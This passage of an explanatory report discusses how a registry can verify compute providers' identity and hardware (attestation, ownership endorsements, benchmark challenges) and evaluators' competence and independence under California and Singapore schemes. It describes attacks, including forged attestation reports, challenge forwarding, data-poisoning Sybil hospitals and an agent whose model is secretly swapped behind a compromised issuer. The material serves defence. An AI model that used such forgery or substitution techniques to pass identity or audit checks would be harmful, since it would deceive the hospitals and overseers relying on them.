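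The issuer, Comodo CA (2018), explained that an employee had revoked the certificate in March 2018 under the company's rules against impersonation. Senior managers then decided that this was a mistake, since Carroll was not known to have tried to deceive anyone, and offered him a new certificate. By April another issuer had also certified the Kentucky company. When Hardeman complained about this on a Mozilla mailing list, Sleevi replied that the certificate fully complied with the EV rules (Hardeman, Carroll and Sleevi, 2018).

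DigiCert (2018), a competing issuer, described a partial remedy in which its software compares each EV request with earlier certificates. If another customer already holds one for that organisation, staff normally ask that customer to confirm the request. This can't help a company that has never bought a certificate from DigiCert. Similarly, an AI registry can't warn the real Tern Compute if Tern never registered.

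A registry operator can't fairly reject an honest company because a more famous one has the same name. It can hold similar names for manual review and show the place of incorporation, company number and domain beside every name. The hospital's software should then look up Tern by the company number or domain in the hospital's contract, because a search by name might return two companies called Tern Compute and leave an employee to guess. Chrome and Firefox stopped showing company names in the address bar in 2019.

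### Enrolling Tern Compute

A careful operator could enrol Tern as follows.

1. Tern's representative submits its legal name, company number, domain and public key.
2. The operator replies with a challenge, which contains a fresh random number, the registry's name and the application number. Tern signs it with its private key, and the operator checks the signature against the submitted public key.
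3. Tern publishes a second random code, together with the key's fingerprint, in its domain's DNS records. The operator looks it up from several networks.
4. The reviewer fetches the company record and looks for recent changes.
5. The reviewer calls an independently found number and reaches a director, who confirms the application and reads out the key's fingerprint.
6. The operator signs an entry with the name, company number, domain, key, date of the checks and an expiry date.

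Public keys are not secret, so without the challenge in step 2, a fraudster could register a respected evaluator's public key as their own. The evaluator's signed reports would then also pass the signature check under the fraudster's name. As in the hospital's lookup, the random number prevents an old signature from being reused. The registry's name guards against a fraudster who runs another website and passes the registry's challenge to the evaluator disguised as a login request. The evaluator's software can detect from the name that the challenge is for a registry and reject it.

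The signature still doesn't show which person or program used the key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run AI agents on shared API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in. If Tern's staff share a signing key, the operator can't tell whether an authorised manager or a disgruntled technician used it.

A fraudster who owned tern-compute.net and copied the real Tern's company number would pass steps 2, 3 and 4. Only the call connects the key to the company, because the director reads out the fingerprint instead of just saying yes.

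The operator has to repeat the checks when an entry expires. If a full check took two hours and entries lasted a year, the invented registry's 220 entries would need 440 hours of work annually, about a quarter of one employee's time. Software can look up every domain and company record each night for almost nothing, so the operator can notice a dissolved company before its entry expires.

Tern can change its key by signing the new key with the old one, as IANA did when it changed the DNS root key. It also answers a fresh challenge with the new key. The operator should tell Tern's existing contacts and wait a few days before making the change, in case a thief has the old key. If Tern has lost its old key, it has to go through the full enrolment again. An impostor will claim to have lost the key, so a quicker route for customers who have lost theirs would also be open to impostors. The flaw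 at Companies House was a shortcut of this kind.

### Testing an identity-gated registry

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tests how well a registry of checked identities protects against an attacker who can create any number of fake ones. The paper studies federated learning among hospitals, which train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends an update to a central program, which combines the updates.

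The researchers divided the records of one hospital system among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. In their design, an authority examines a hospital's licence and signs a credential with an issue date and an expiry date. A program on a blockchain accepts updates only from hospitals that the authority has approved. It also rejects any credential older than the hospital's latest revocation, so nobody can undo a revocation by presenting an earlier credential. The training runs used a simpler version, in which the authority itself adds hospitals to the list of approved ones.

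The attacker added up to 15 fake hospitals, or 60% of all participants. The system accepted none of the following attempts.

| Attempt | Times tried |
|---|---|
| A fake hospital adds itself to the approved list during training | 385 |
| A fake hospital submits an update during training | 15,785 |
| An outsider does either of these in separate tests | 62 |
| Someone presents a forged, borrowed or expired credential | 3 |
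| Someone reuses an old credential or submits an update after revocation | 4 |
| Someone swaps an update after registering it, or sends it under another name | 6 |

The figure of 15,785 is less impressive than it looks, because the same 385 fakes tried once in each of 41 training rounds and failed the same simple test every time.

Keeping the fakes out protected the model. The researchers scored the model by the probability that it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one attack, ten fake hospitals trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. With the registry in place, the model scored 0.873, practically the same as without an attack. Without the registry, the score fell to 0.186 even when the researchers took the median of all the updates, a common defence that works as long as most participants are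 honest. Another defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to participants whose updates are suspiciously alike. It withstood this attack, but the model's score fell to 0.464 when five fakes sent varied random updates.

Nobody in these tests tried to deceive the authority. The researchers' proof assumes that the authority is honest and its signing key is safe, and they say that a careless or corrupt issuer would make the Sybil attack possible again. Zero accepted attempts is therefore evidence that the software enforces the approved list, but not that the list is right. If reviewers wrongly approved 2% of forged applications, an attacker who submitted 500 would on average obtain ten credentials, as many as there were honest hospitals, unless someone noticed the surge. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe a similar risk for AI agents. An attacker who compromises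 an issuer can have it vouch for an agent whose underlying model the attacker has secretly replaced. The researchers suggest comparing the agent's behaviour with its registered profile, which doesn't depend on the issuer.

The registry also did not protect against approved hospitals that misbehaved. When the largest hospital reversed its outcomes, the average score fell from 0.872 to 0.746, and when the two largest did so, it fell to 0.411. Combining the registry with the median kept the score at about 0.893 in both cases. An AI registry that draws panels of evaluators needs the same combination, because checking an evaluator's identity doesn't show how it will vote once admitted.

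The authority mattered more than the blockchain, since Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary certificates from the same authority would exclude fakes equally well at negligible cost. The blockchain adds a record of admissions that outsiders can inspect. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $28 per training round on Ethereum's main network and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A transparency log would provide much of that record without the fees.

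### Proving a check without showing the passport

A registry that verifies directors may accumulate passport scans that thieves would want. It can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a proof in an identity system for the owners of AI agents. An approved institution examines a person's documents and signs a credential. The person's device then computes a proof that they hold an unexpired credential from that institution and are not under sanctions. The registry's software can check the proof without receiving the person's name.

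The institution still has to examine the documents and the person. If a forged passport fools it, the proof will still pass verification, and the registry will have no photograph or date of birth that might reveal the mistake. The registry operator also has to decide which institutions to trust and find out when they withdraw a credential. A bank may be a reasonable choice, but an unfamiliar foreign agency may approve anyone who pays.

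For a compute provider, such a proof protects only the privacy of its staff, because the company's name has to appear in the entry anyway. Tern's director could use one to avoid sending a passport scan. The operator would still have to call Tern, since a proof that someone is a real person with a valid passport doesn't show that Tern has authorised them to register its key.

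## Checking that a compute provider has the hardware it claims

The call in which the director reads out the key's fingerprint confirms that the key belongs to Tern Compute, but not that Tern has the processors it advertises or keeps them in a guarded building. An attestation can help confirm that Tern has the processors, but not where they are, so somebody else has to vouch for their location.

### How a processor signs a report

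AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both protect a virtual machine by encrypting its memory, and both can produce attestations. An Intel processor with TDX contains a secret from which it derives a signing key. Intel issues a certificate for the matching public key, which also contains a number identifying the machine, the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). The signing key certifies a working key, which signs the attestations. Anyone who has Intel's root public key can therefore check the signatures that link Intel to the machine and the machine to the attestation.

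Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* walks customers who rent such virtual machines through the procedure. For the hospital, it would go as follows.

1. The hospital's software sends a fresh random number to the virtual machine.
2. The processor puts this number in a report, together with the fingerprint of the firmware that started the virtual machine, and signs the report.
3. The software follows the signatures back to Intel's root key and checks that Intel hasn't revoked any of the certificates.
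4. It checks that the report contains the number it sent.
5. It compares the firmware's fingerprint with one that Google has signed and published.
6. It reads the PPID from the certificate and looks it up in a registry.

If the hospital relies on the random number alone, a fraudster's server could pass it to a genuine machine elsewhere, return that machine's valid report and keep the patient records the hospital then sends. To prevent this, the virtual machine should also put the fingerprint of its own public key in the report, and the hospital should encrypt the records so that only the holder of the matching private key can read them.

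Base's *Registrar* describes a working registry that checks the key in this way. Base is a blockchain network, and its registry lists the signing keys of isolated virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. The registrar rejects a report unless the public key inside it matches the applicant's. It computes each challenge from the registry's address and the applicant's, so nobody can reuse a report for another key or another registry. The challenge for a given applicant and registry never changes, so it would not stop someone from replaying an old report for the same key. To prevent this, the registry also rejects any report that is an hour old or more.

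The hospital should also find out whose signature it is checking. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists reports from the processor itself and from a virtual security chip, which is software that Google manages. A customer who relies on the virtual chip has to trust Google's software as well as the processor. The hospital could also have a service do the checking, but it would then have to trust that service. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives Google Cloud Attestation and Intel Trust Authority as examples. MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review from an American research non-profit, advises implementers to test on each cloud whether they can get the raw report, and whether they can get the chip maker's certificates without going through the provider's own service.

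### What a valid report leaves out

A valid report identifies the software that started but doesn't show what that software does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that Google publishes its firmware but not the source code. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are protected areas of the kind that TDX creates.) A customer can confirm that the firmware is Google's but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn whether it is safe.

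The attestation report also doesn't show who holds the machine or where it is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that anyone could start Google's published firmware on a TDX server in a basement, and the signed measurements would look just like those from a Google data centre.

Until autumn 2025, a customer could argue that nobody had tampered with a machine whose report passed every check. Researchers then disclosed two attacks, WireTap on 30 September and TEE.fail on 28 October. Both let people with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment forge reports that passed the standard checks. One forged report in the TEE.fail demonstration contained nonsensical software fingerprints and still received Intel's highest trust rating. According to the June 2026 review, Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products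 protect against, and no software update can fix the affected Intel processors.

The machine's identifier, the PPID, limits what a forger can do. Someone who has extracted a machine's key can write anything in the report, but the PPID is in a certificate that Intel signed, and altering it would invalidate the signature. The forged report therefore still identifies the machine the key came from. If the hospital accepts only listed machines, all of them in guarded buildings, a forger can't use a key from a server in their garage and would need access to a listed machine.

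A dishonest owner could extract a machine's key at home, move the machine into a respectable data centre and then apply for a listing. An inspector would find the machine at the location given in the application, while the owner forged its reports from somewhere else. On Intel machines, a factory reset replaces the PIID, an identifier that Intel's ownership endorsements use. Reports forged under the old PIID then fail when checked against current endorsements. The registry operator should require this reset after the machine enters the building, and list only the new PIID.

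An Intel report also contains little information about the graphics processors that do most AI work. Nvidia's recent data-centre graphics processors can sign their own reports, with certificates from Nvidia. If Tern's entry lists eight of them, the hospital should ask for a report from each and check that the virtual machine is using those processors.

### Google's registry of its own hosts

Google's public registry now shows which PPIDs belong to its TDX hosts, and Flashbots notes that a lookup takes a single web request. The June review found no such statement from Google for ordinary confidential virtual machines, only reports of internal work on one, so the review is now out of date on this point.

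The example record in Google's walkthrough contains only a region, "us-central1", and the time when Google last provisioned and verified the machine's attestation certificates. That is enough for a hospital that must keep its data in one country. But the example has no signature, so a saved copy wouldn't prove to an auditor what Google's registry contained on the day the hospital looked. A registry operator could solve this by doing the lookup itself and putting the result in its own signed list.

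The lookup alone doesn't distinguish Tern from Google's other customers, because a fraudster can rent a virtual machine from Google for a few dollars and get a genuine host with a genuine record. Google therefore also places in each report a fingerprint of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number. In the walkthrough, the checking program runs on the virtual machine and gets these details from a service there, which suits a customer checking its own machine. A hospital should get Tern's details from the registry entry instead, because a fraudster's machine would supply the fraudster's own details. The hospital needs both the lookup and the fingerprint check, since a forger can write Tern's details into a false report but can't give it the PPID of a Google host.

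The same PPID can appear in reports from several providers, because many virtual machines share one host. An operator that treats a repeated PPID as proof of a Sybil attack would wrongly reject some honest providers.

### Intel's ownership endorsements

Google's registry can't help if Tern keeps its own servers in a commercial data centre. Microsoft and Amazon also sign statements that a machine is running in their clouds, but each uses its own format. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a common format that any owner of Intel machines can use.

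It relies on two identifiers, which Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain. The Processor Registration ID (PRID) is permanent. The Platform Instance Identity (PIID) is a number that the machine generates when it first starts and replaces after a factory reset. A provider records the PRIDs of the processors it buys. Intel signs a manifest that ties the machine's PIID to those processors, and the provider then signs an endorsement for that PIID. The hospital's software compares the PIID in the endorsement with the one in the attestation evidence. An operator that lists machines by PIID alone should also ask for the PRIDs, because an owner could otherwise reset one machine repeatedly and register it as a new one each time.

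*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies that the endorsement ties one PIID to the name of one owner, preferably a web domain, between a start date and an end date. A provider with 10,000 machines signs 10,000 small files, which software can do overnight, but keeping the inventory accurate takes more work.

Anyone can sign such a file, including a fraudster who names Tern as the owner. Bronk and colleagues leave users to decide whose signatures to accept and to get those signers' certificates some other way. A signed registry is well suited to supplying these certificates. Tern's entry could contain the certificate Tern uses to sign its endorsements, and the registry operator would not have to list every machine.

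The endorsement also adds only the owner's name, with no field for an address. If Google signs an endorsement, the hospital can reasonably assume that the machine is in a Google data centre, because Google keeps its servers there. If Tern signs one for a server in its garage, the endorsement is true, but the hospital can't learn from it where the server is. To show where its server is, a small provider therefore needs a signature from someone else, such as the company that runs the data centre. The format allows the signer and the owner to be different parties, but the hospital's software has to check both names.

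A provider cannot cancel a single endorsement in this format, and endorsements made with Intel's signing program last five years by default. If a thief took a machine six months after its endorsement and never reset it, the machine could keep passing the check for another four and a half years. The provider can revoke the certificate used to sign the endorsement, but that also cancels every other endorsement signed with it. A provider that had signed endorsements for 500 machines with one certificate would have to reissue 499 of them to cancel one. Monthly endorsements would be safer, and the registry operator could add stolen machines to its signed list of withdrawn keys.

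The June review described Intel's tools as unavailable, which was already slightly out of date. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice on Intel's user forum, Benny_Intel had announced a first program that extracts the identifiers. By July, Bronk and colleagues could point to free programs for signing and checking endorsements. Adoption may take longer. The review's author expects providers to wait until Intel puts the endorsement inside the report, to avoid building a system they might soon have to replace. AMD has announced nothing similar.

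### Checking the host's software as well

An ownership endorsement identifies a machine's owner but gives no evidence about the software running outside the customer's virtual machine, including the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines. A dishonest employee could install an altered hypervisor on a properly endorsed server and use it to spy on the customer, for example by watching how the virtual machine uses memory.

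Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) addresses this with a second chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which many servers contain. The TPM records fingerprints of the software that loads when the server starts. When one customer rents a whole server, DCEA takes four steps.

1. The server starts in a special Intel mode that clears the TPM's records. The TPM then records fingerprints of the early startup code and the host software.
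2. The TPM creates a signing key and locks it, so that it works only if the records match the approved software. A certificate from the provider connects the TPM to a known machine.
3. The customer's virtual machine puts the fingerprint of the TPM's public key in its own Intel report.
4. The hospital sends fresh random numbers and receives one report from the processor and one from the TPM. It checks both signatures, the key's fingerprint and whether the startup measurements in the two reports agree.

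Step 3 is meant to stop someone from running the virtual machine in a basement and forwarding the TPM's part of the challenge to a real cloud server. The report from the basement machine would contain the fingerprint of a different TPM key. The hospital can also set a time limit for both answers, which makes long-distance forwarding noticeable.

DCEA still requires the hospital to trust the provider to guard the building and issue correct certificates, but not to run honest host software. It also requires much more work from the provider, which must give customers access to the TPM and support the special startup mode. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who helped design DCEA, acknowledge that many providers may not want to do this. Their prototype runs on Google Cloud, and AMD's processors would need a workaround because they lack some of the registers it uses. The two expect POE to become the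 standard and consider it sufficient for most users, which is credible because POE is the alternative to their own design.

### Human witnesses

All these methods need the provider's cooperation. The Proof of Cloud registry can list a machine even if the company that hosts it signs nothing, because members of the alliance verify who controls the hardware. The plan has three levels. People check the hardware at the first level, DCEA's method is the basis of the second, and the third adds continuous monitoring. Only the first was operating in June 2026.

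A customer can send a machine's attestation to the Proof of Cloud Alliance's *trust server*, which checks the machine against a list of approved ones using a shortened fingerprint of its PPID. The server returns a signed token that the customer can show to others. Another version of *trust server* also covers AMD machines and refuses any that the alliance has revoked.

The members' promotional material describes a stronger system than outsiders could verify in June. iExec mentions a public, permanent record, but the review found only a website that checks one report at a time and no way for the public to search the record. The server software can also run with a single signer, so a relying party should find out how many members signed its token. Some members are not neutral. Phala, for example, sells cloud services on the kind of hardware that the alliance lists.

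Human checks take a lot of labor when there are many machines. If each of 200 providers had 50 machines and a witness needed ten minutes per machine, one round would take nearly 1,700 hours of work. With three witnesses per machine, it would take 5,000. Someone would also have to check again whenever a provider moved or replaced a server.

| Remedy | Who vouches | What it ties together | Cost of adding machines | Whom the user trusts besides the chip maker |
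|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's host registry | Google, in an online record | PPID to a Google region | Almost nothing for Google, but no other company can join | Google, including its records |
| Ownership endorsement (POE) | The owner or its delegate, with a signature | PIID to an owner's name | One small signed file per machine | The signer, its inventory and whoever supplied its certificate |
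| DCEA | The provider, through the TPM's certificate | The virtual machine's report to a TPM and the host's software | Changes to how each server starts | The provider's building and certificates, and the TPM's maker |
| Proof of Cloud, first level | Members of the alliance | PPID to a known facility | A human check of every machine | The witnesses and those who sign for them |

For Tern's servers in a commercial data centre, an endorsement from the data centre company is probably the best of these options, if the company will sign one. If it won't, witnesses are the practical alternative. A provider that rents its machines from Google can use Google's lookup today.

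None of the four protects the hospital if the party vouching for a server is dishonest, such as a data centre manager who quietly sells an endorsed server without resetting it. According to the review, a government can also order a cloud company to hand over data and forbid it from telling the customer.

### A valid report from an unlisted machine

Suppose Tern's entry lists twelve machines by PPID, all in one data centre. The hospital's software connects to Tern's server and receives a report. The signatures lead back to Intel, Intel has revoked nothing, the random number is correct and the firmware is the expected version. But the PPID in the report begins with 9d41, and none of the twelve PPIDs in the entry begins that way.

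The software should stop before it sends any records. A green tick for "valid attestation" would mislead the hospital's staff here, because a server in a garage would get the same tick.

The explanation may be innocent, such as Tern buying a thirteenth server or replacing a faulty processor. But a fraudster may have diverted the hospital's connection to their own machine, or Tern may have moved the work to cheaper premises. The report looks the same in all these cases, so studying it more closely won't show which one happened. The hospital should do the following instead.

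1. Its software downloads the latest list, in case Tern has recently added the machine.
2. It connects again and sends a new random number. If one of the twelve listed machines answers and passes every check, the work can go ahead there.
3. If the machine is still unlisted, an employee calls Tern on the number in the contract and asks about it.
4. If the machine is Tern's, Tern applies to the registry operator to have it added. The operator checks where it is, as it would for any new machine. It should not simply copy the PPID from Tern's email, because the list would then contain whatever Tern chose to put on it.
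5. If Tern has never heard of the machine, the hospital sends the report to the operator, who can warn other customers.

Secret Network's *Semi-Permissioned Model* describes software that applies the same rule. Secret Network is a blockchain that, like several others, restricted who could join after the 2025 attacks. A machine outside Microsoft's cloud can join only if its identifier is on a list in the network's software. If it isn't, the owner sees a message that the machine is unknown and that they should contact the developers.

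The hospital should also decide in advance what happens when its software can't reach the registry. If Base's registrar fails to download Amazon's lists of revoked certificates, it carries on and tries again later, though it always refuses a certificate that its own records mark as revoked. This is reasonable for a service that has to stay available. A hospital can wait a day to train a model but can't take back leaked records, so it should treat a machine it can't look up as unlisted.

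The operator has to remove machines as carefully as it adds them. On Base, revoking a certificate doesn't remove the keys that the registry admitted with it, so someone has to remove them separately. An AI registry with the same design would keep listing Tern's machines after the chip maker revoked their certificates.

### Testing hardware that can't sign reports

Many older and cheaper processors can't produce attestations. If the operator relies on the applicant's own software to report its hardware, the applicant can easily invent processors, as happened in 2024 when fake ones flooded the list of the marketplace io.net. The operator can at least give the applicant's machine a task that a weaker machine could not finish in time.

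Suppose Tern advertises a graphics processor that can perform 500 trillion operations a second. The operator's program generates two square tables of whole numbers, *A* and *B*, from a random seed, and the machine must multiply them. With *n* = 16,384 rows, this takes about 2*n*³, or 8.8 trillion, operations. The fingerprint of the result becomes the seed for the next two tables, so the machine can't start later rounds early. After 1,000 rounds, it must submit all the fingerprints. The advertised processor would take about 18 seconds, and one 30% as fast would take about 59.

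The operator can check the results without repeating all this work. It picks ten rounds at random and asks for the full result, *C*, of each. For each *C*, it chooses a random column *r* of zeros and ones and checks whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the check fails at least half of the time, so the chance that a wrong *C* passes 20 such checks is less than one in a million. The 20 checks take about 60*n*² multiplications for each *C*, some 270 times fewer than computing it. If the machine invented the results of half the rounds, all ten picks would be genuine only about once in a thousand attempts.

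A memory challenge tests whether a processor has as much fast memory as the provider claims. Suppose the provider claims 80 gigabytes. The operator's program fills 76 of them with data generated from a random seed, so that recomputing a missing piece takes longer than reading it. The machine must then read all the data 100 times, in an order that depends on the previous pass. At 3,000 gigabytes a second, this takes about 2.5 seconds. A processor with room for only 40 gigabytes would have to fetch the other 36 from the server's ordinary memory in each pass. Over a connection that carries 60 gigabytes a second, the 100 passes would take about a minute.

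Both tests show that a sufficiently capable machine answered, but not who owns it. If such a processor rents for $3 an hour, an applicant who falsely claims to own 100 can rent that many for a one-hour test for $300. Repeating the tests at unpredictable times makes this more expensive, because the applicant has to keep the rented processors available. An applicant who does this can provide the computing power, but as a reseller who may have no control over the building that houses the processors.

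Someone could also register one machine under fifty names. The operator can detect this by testing all fifty entries at once, because one machine would need about 15 minutes for work that fifty machines would finish in 18 seconds. Testing only a few entries at a time isn't enough, because one new processor three times as fast as the advertised model can pass as three of them.

Forwarding is harder to detect. A fraudster's server can pass the whole challenge to a real machine 1,000 kilometres away. The round trip through optical fibre adds only about a hundredth of a second, which nobody would notice in an 18-second test. The fraudster's server would also see everything that the hospital later sent through it.

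Passing these tests therefore doesn't justify sending a machine patient records. For work on public data, a customer can get some assurance about the results by giving the same job to several providers, because one honest provider is enough to reveal that another's answer is wrong. Doing this with patient records would make a leak more likely, because each additional provider could leak them.

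## Checking that an evaluator is competent and independent

Clients pay an evaluator for its judgement, which can't be verified by having a processor sign a report or finish a set of multiplications in 18 seconds. An attestation could at most show that a certain test program ran on a certain AI model and gave it a score of, say, 87%. It couldn't show whether the test suited the question, whether anyone investigated the odd results, or whether the developer had promised the evaluator more work in return for a good score.

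Suppose that Larch Assurance, another invented company, applies for an entry as an evaluator and offers to test medical chatbots for leaks of patient data. Its application makes five claims, which the registry operator can check separately:

- Larch legally exists.
- Its staff can find such leaks.
- It is independent of the companies it audits.
- It stays within the scope of what it has shown it can do.
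- The people who sign its reports have the authority to sign them.

The operator can find out whether Larch exists from company records and a phone call, as it did for Tern Compute, but the other claims need different evidence.

### Testing competence

The operator can start by checking Larch's earlier work. It should ask for a list of all audits from the past year, pick some at random and call those clients on numbers it has found independently. If it asks only for three references, Larch will name its happiest clients, who may be happy because they wanted a clean report and got one. The operator should ask each client what access Larch had, which faults it found and what the client changed afterwards. For at least one audit, a specialist should get the client's permission to see the raw results and repeat a few of the tests.

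A new company has no earlier work, and an old one may have done poor work for clients who didn't notice, so the operator can also give Larch test cases with known answers. The operator takes 40 copies of a small chatbot and trains 20 of them to reveal a fictional patient's details in certain circumstances, such as when a question mentions a particular drug. It gives the other 20 harmless extra training, so that Larch can't pick out the faulty ones by checking which files have changed. Larch then has a week to report which copies leak the details.

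Suppose Larch passes if it finds at least 16 of the 20 leaks and raises no more than four false alarms. The limit on false alarms matters because an evaluator that called every copy leaky would otherwise get full marks. Someone who tossed a coin for each copy would find 16 or more leaks with probability

[C(20, 16) + C(20, 17) + C(20, 18) + C(20, 19) + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%.

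The chance of staying within the limit on false alarms is the same, so the coin-tosser passes about once in 29,000 attempts. An evaluator that on average finds 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound copies passes 92% of the time. One that finds only 70% of leaks, with the same false alarm rate, passes 23% of the time, but has a 54% chance of passing at least one of three such tests. The operator should therefore limit retakes and build new cases for each one, since applicants may share the answers.

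A planted leak may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so a pass is good evidence only that the evaluator can find faults similar to those in the test. Larch might also send its two best people to the test and leave the real audits to trainees. To discourage this, the operator can list the people who passed in Larch's registry entry and require one of them to sign each report.

The entry should also state the scope of the test. Larch's result supports the statement "tests text chatbots for leaks of personal data", but it's no evidence that Larch can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Often there is no agreed standard for a competent test. In a 2024 passage quoted by California's Senate Judiciary Committee, the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended that evaluators in such cases show their work so that others can evaluate it.

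### Who owns and pays the evaluator

An evaluator who can find a leak may still have reasons not to report it. The operator should have Larch sign a declaration stating who owns it, what share of its income comes from each client, who refers clients to it, what else it sells to clients, and which of its staff have worked for them. Company records can confirm some of the ownership, and Larch's accountant can confirm the income. The operator has to trust Larch for the rest, but a false declaration gives the operator a clear reason to remove Larch's entry.

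According to the text at CalMatters, California's AB 1405, which creates the state's AI Auditor Registry, bars a registered auditor from auditing a company if the auditor has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The auditor also may not audit its own work, such as a system it helped design. Anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months may not take part in the audit.

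The law is more lenient about auditors who move to the company they audited. An individual may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on the audit, but may do so the day after that work ends. The July 2025 version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months (California Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods in both directions for auditors of the most capable AI systems.

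The audited company usually pays for the audit, and AB 1405 allows reasonable payment. A companion law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), covers a smaller group of state-designated evaluators, who may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of a contract next year. If one developer supplied 60% of Larch's income, both would know, without any written agreement, that Larch might lose that income if its report were critical.

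Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they are less dependent on their clients. The registry could, for example, collect the fee and choose the evaluator by lot. Larch would then have little reason to please a particular developer, but an attacker would have more reason to fill the registry with fake evaluators, because they would win some of the draws.

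### Registration, accreditation and endorsement

Registration records that someone applied and supplied certain information. Accreditation means a body has examined an applicant's competence for a stated scope and found it sufficient. An endorsement is a third party's signed statement vouching for an entry, such as a former client's confirmation that Larch tested its chatbot. An evaluator's website might show all three as similar-looking badges.

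To register under AB 1405, an auditor has to supply its name, certifications and description, a list of the laws under which it audits, and a standard operating procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. It also has to explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law doesn't require the state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, to check any of this or to test auditors, though the agency could add requirements by regulation before the registry opens. The July 2025 version required the auditor's legal name and physical address, but the final version requires only a business name and contact information, which makes the auditor harder to match with a company record.

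The law requires the people who carry out an audit to have the necessary skills between them, but the agency might not learn of a violation unless someone complained. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or punish them for it. The agency may investigate but doesn't have to. Before it removes an auditor, it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem. It must keep complaints for as long as the auditor stays registered and for ten years after that, but the law doesn't require it to publish them. An AI registry could improve on this by publishing how many complaints it has received about each evaluator and how it resolved them. A hospital could then see a pattern of complaints before the registry's operator decides to remove the evaluator.

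The registry may be expensive even without tests. According to the Appropriations Committee, the Government Operations Agency estimated that the July 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The committee says this covers the website, staff, complaints and enforcement, but doesn't mention examining auditors. If 200 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the whole cost, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year, which could exclude small evaluators. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it.

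Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill lacked meaningful professional requirements and came before there were enough standards or qualified auditors. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, argued that companies looking for their first auditor would find the candidates' experience and qualifications in one place. The final law fits both views, because it makes auditors easier to find but leaves customers to check elsewhere whether those auditors are competent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she considered the new framework a first step.

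SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. It lets the agency designate auditors with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028 the agency must write the criteria, covering at least the applicant's methods, technical staff and independence, and say what documents it needs to verify an application. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. A designated organization must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The scheme's strictness will depend on the criteria, which the agency has yet to write.

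No company has to hire one of these organisations. Under an earlier version of the law, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final law treats an audit as relevant evidence that doesn't decide the case. This makes a favourable report less valuable to a developer, which probably reduces the temptation to buy one from a careless evaluator.

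Singapore's scheme is for companies that test generative AI applications. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five criteria: technical competence, good standing, finances, capacity to do the work, and whether the services a company advertises match what it can do. The foundation checks an applicant's testing services against published guidelines, such as the government's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation warns customers that an accreditation covers only a defined set of risks and that a test doesn't cover later changes to the system. It expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026.

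The five criteria don't include independence from the company under test. A tester owned by a chatbot developer could apparently meet all of them and then test that developer's chatbot, so a hospital would still have to ask who owns the tester.

| Scheme | What the operator examines before approval | Rules on independence | Later checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | The law requires no examination | Detailed rules on interests, own work and jobs | Complaints; auditors must report important changes within 90 days | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |
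| California, SB 813 | Qualifications, methods, staff and conflicts of interest | No control by the audited company and no fee that depends on the result | Yearly reports; the agency can suspend or end a designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Singapore | Testing services, track record, finances, capacity and scope | None among the published criteria | Renewal every 12 months | Opening planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
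| Brundage and colleagues | Skills, with different tiers and specialties | Financial disclosure, standard contracts and waiting periods | A supervisory body that can withdraw accreditation | Proposal |

The supervisory body in the last row would be a non-profit "auditor of auditors", and the government would approve its standards. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, but this part of the plan would also put their employers under supervision.

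### How much a report assures

A competent and independent evaluator can still do a quick audit because that is what the client paid for. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less of that information on trust and examines the whole organisation.

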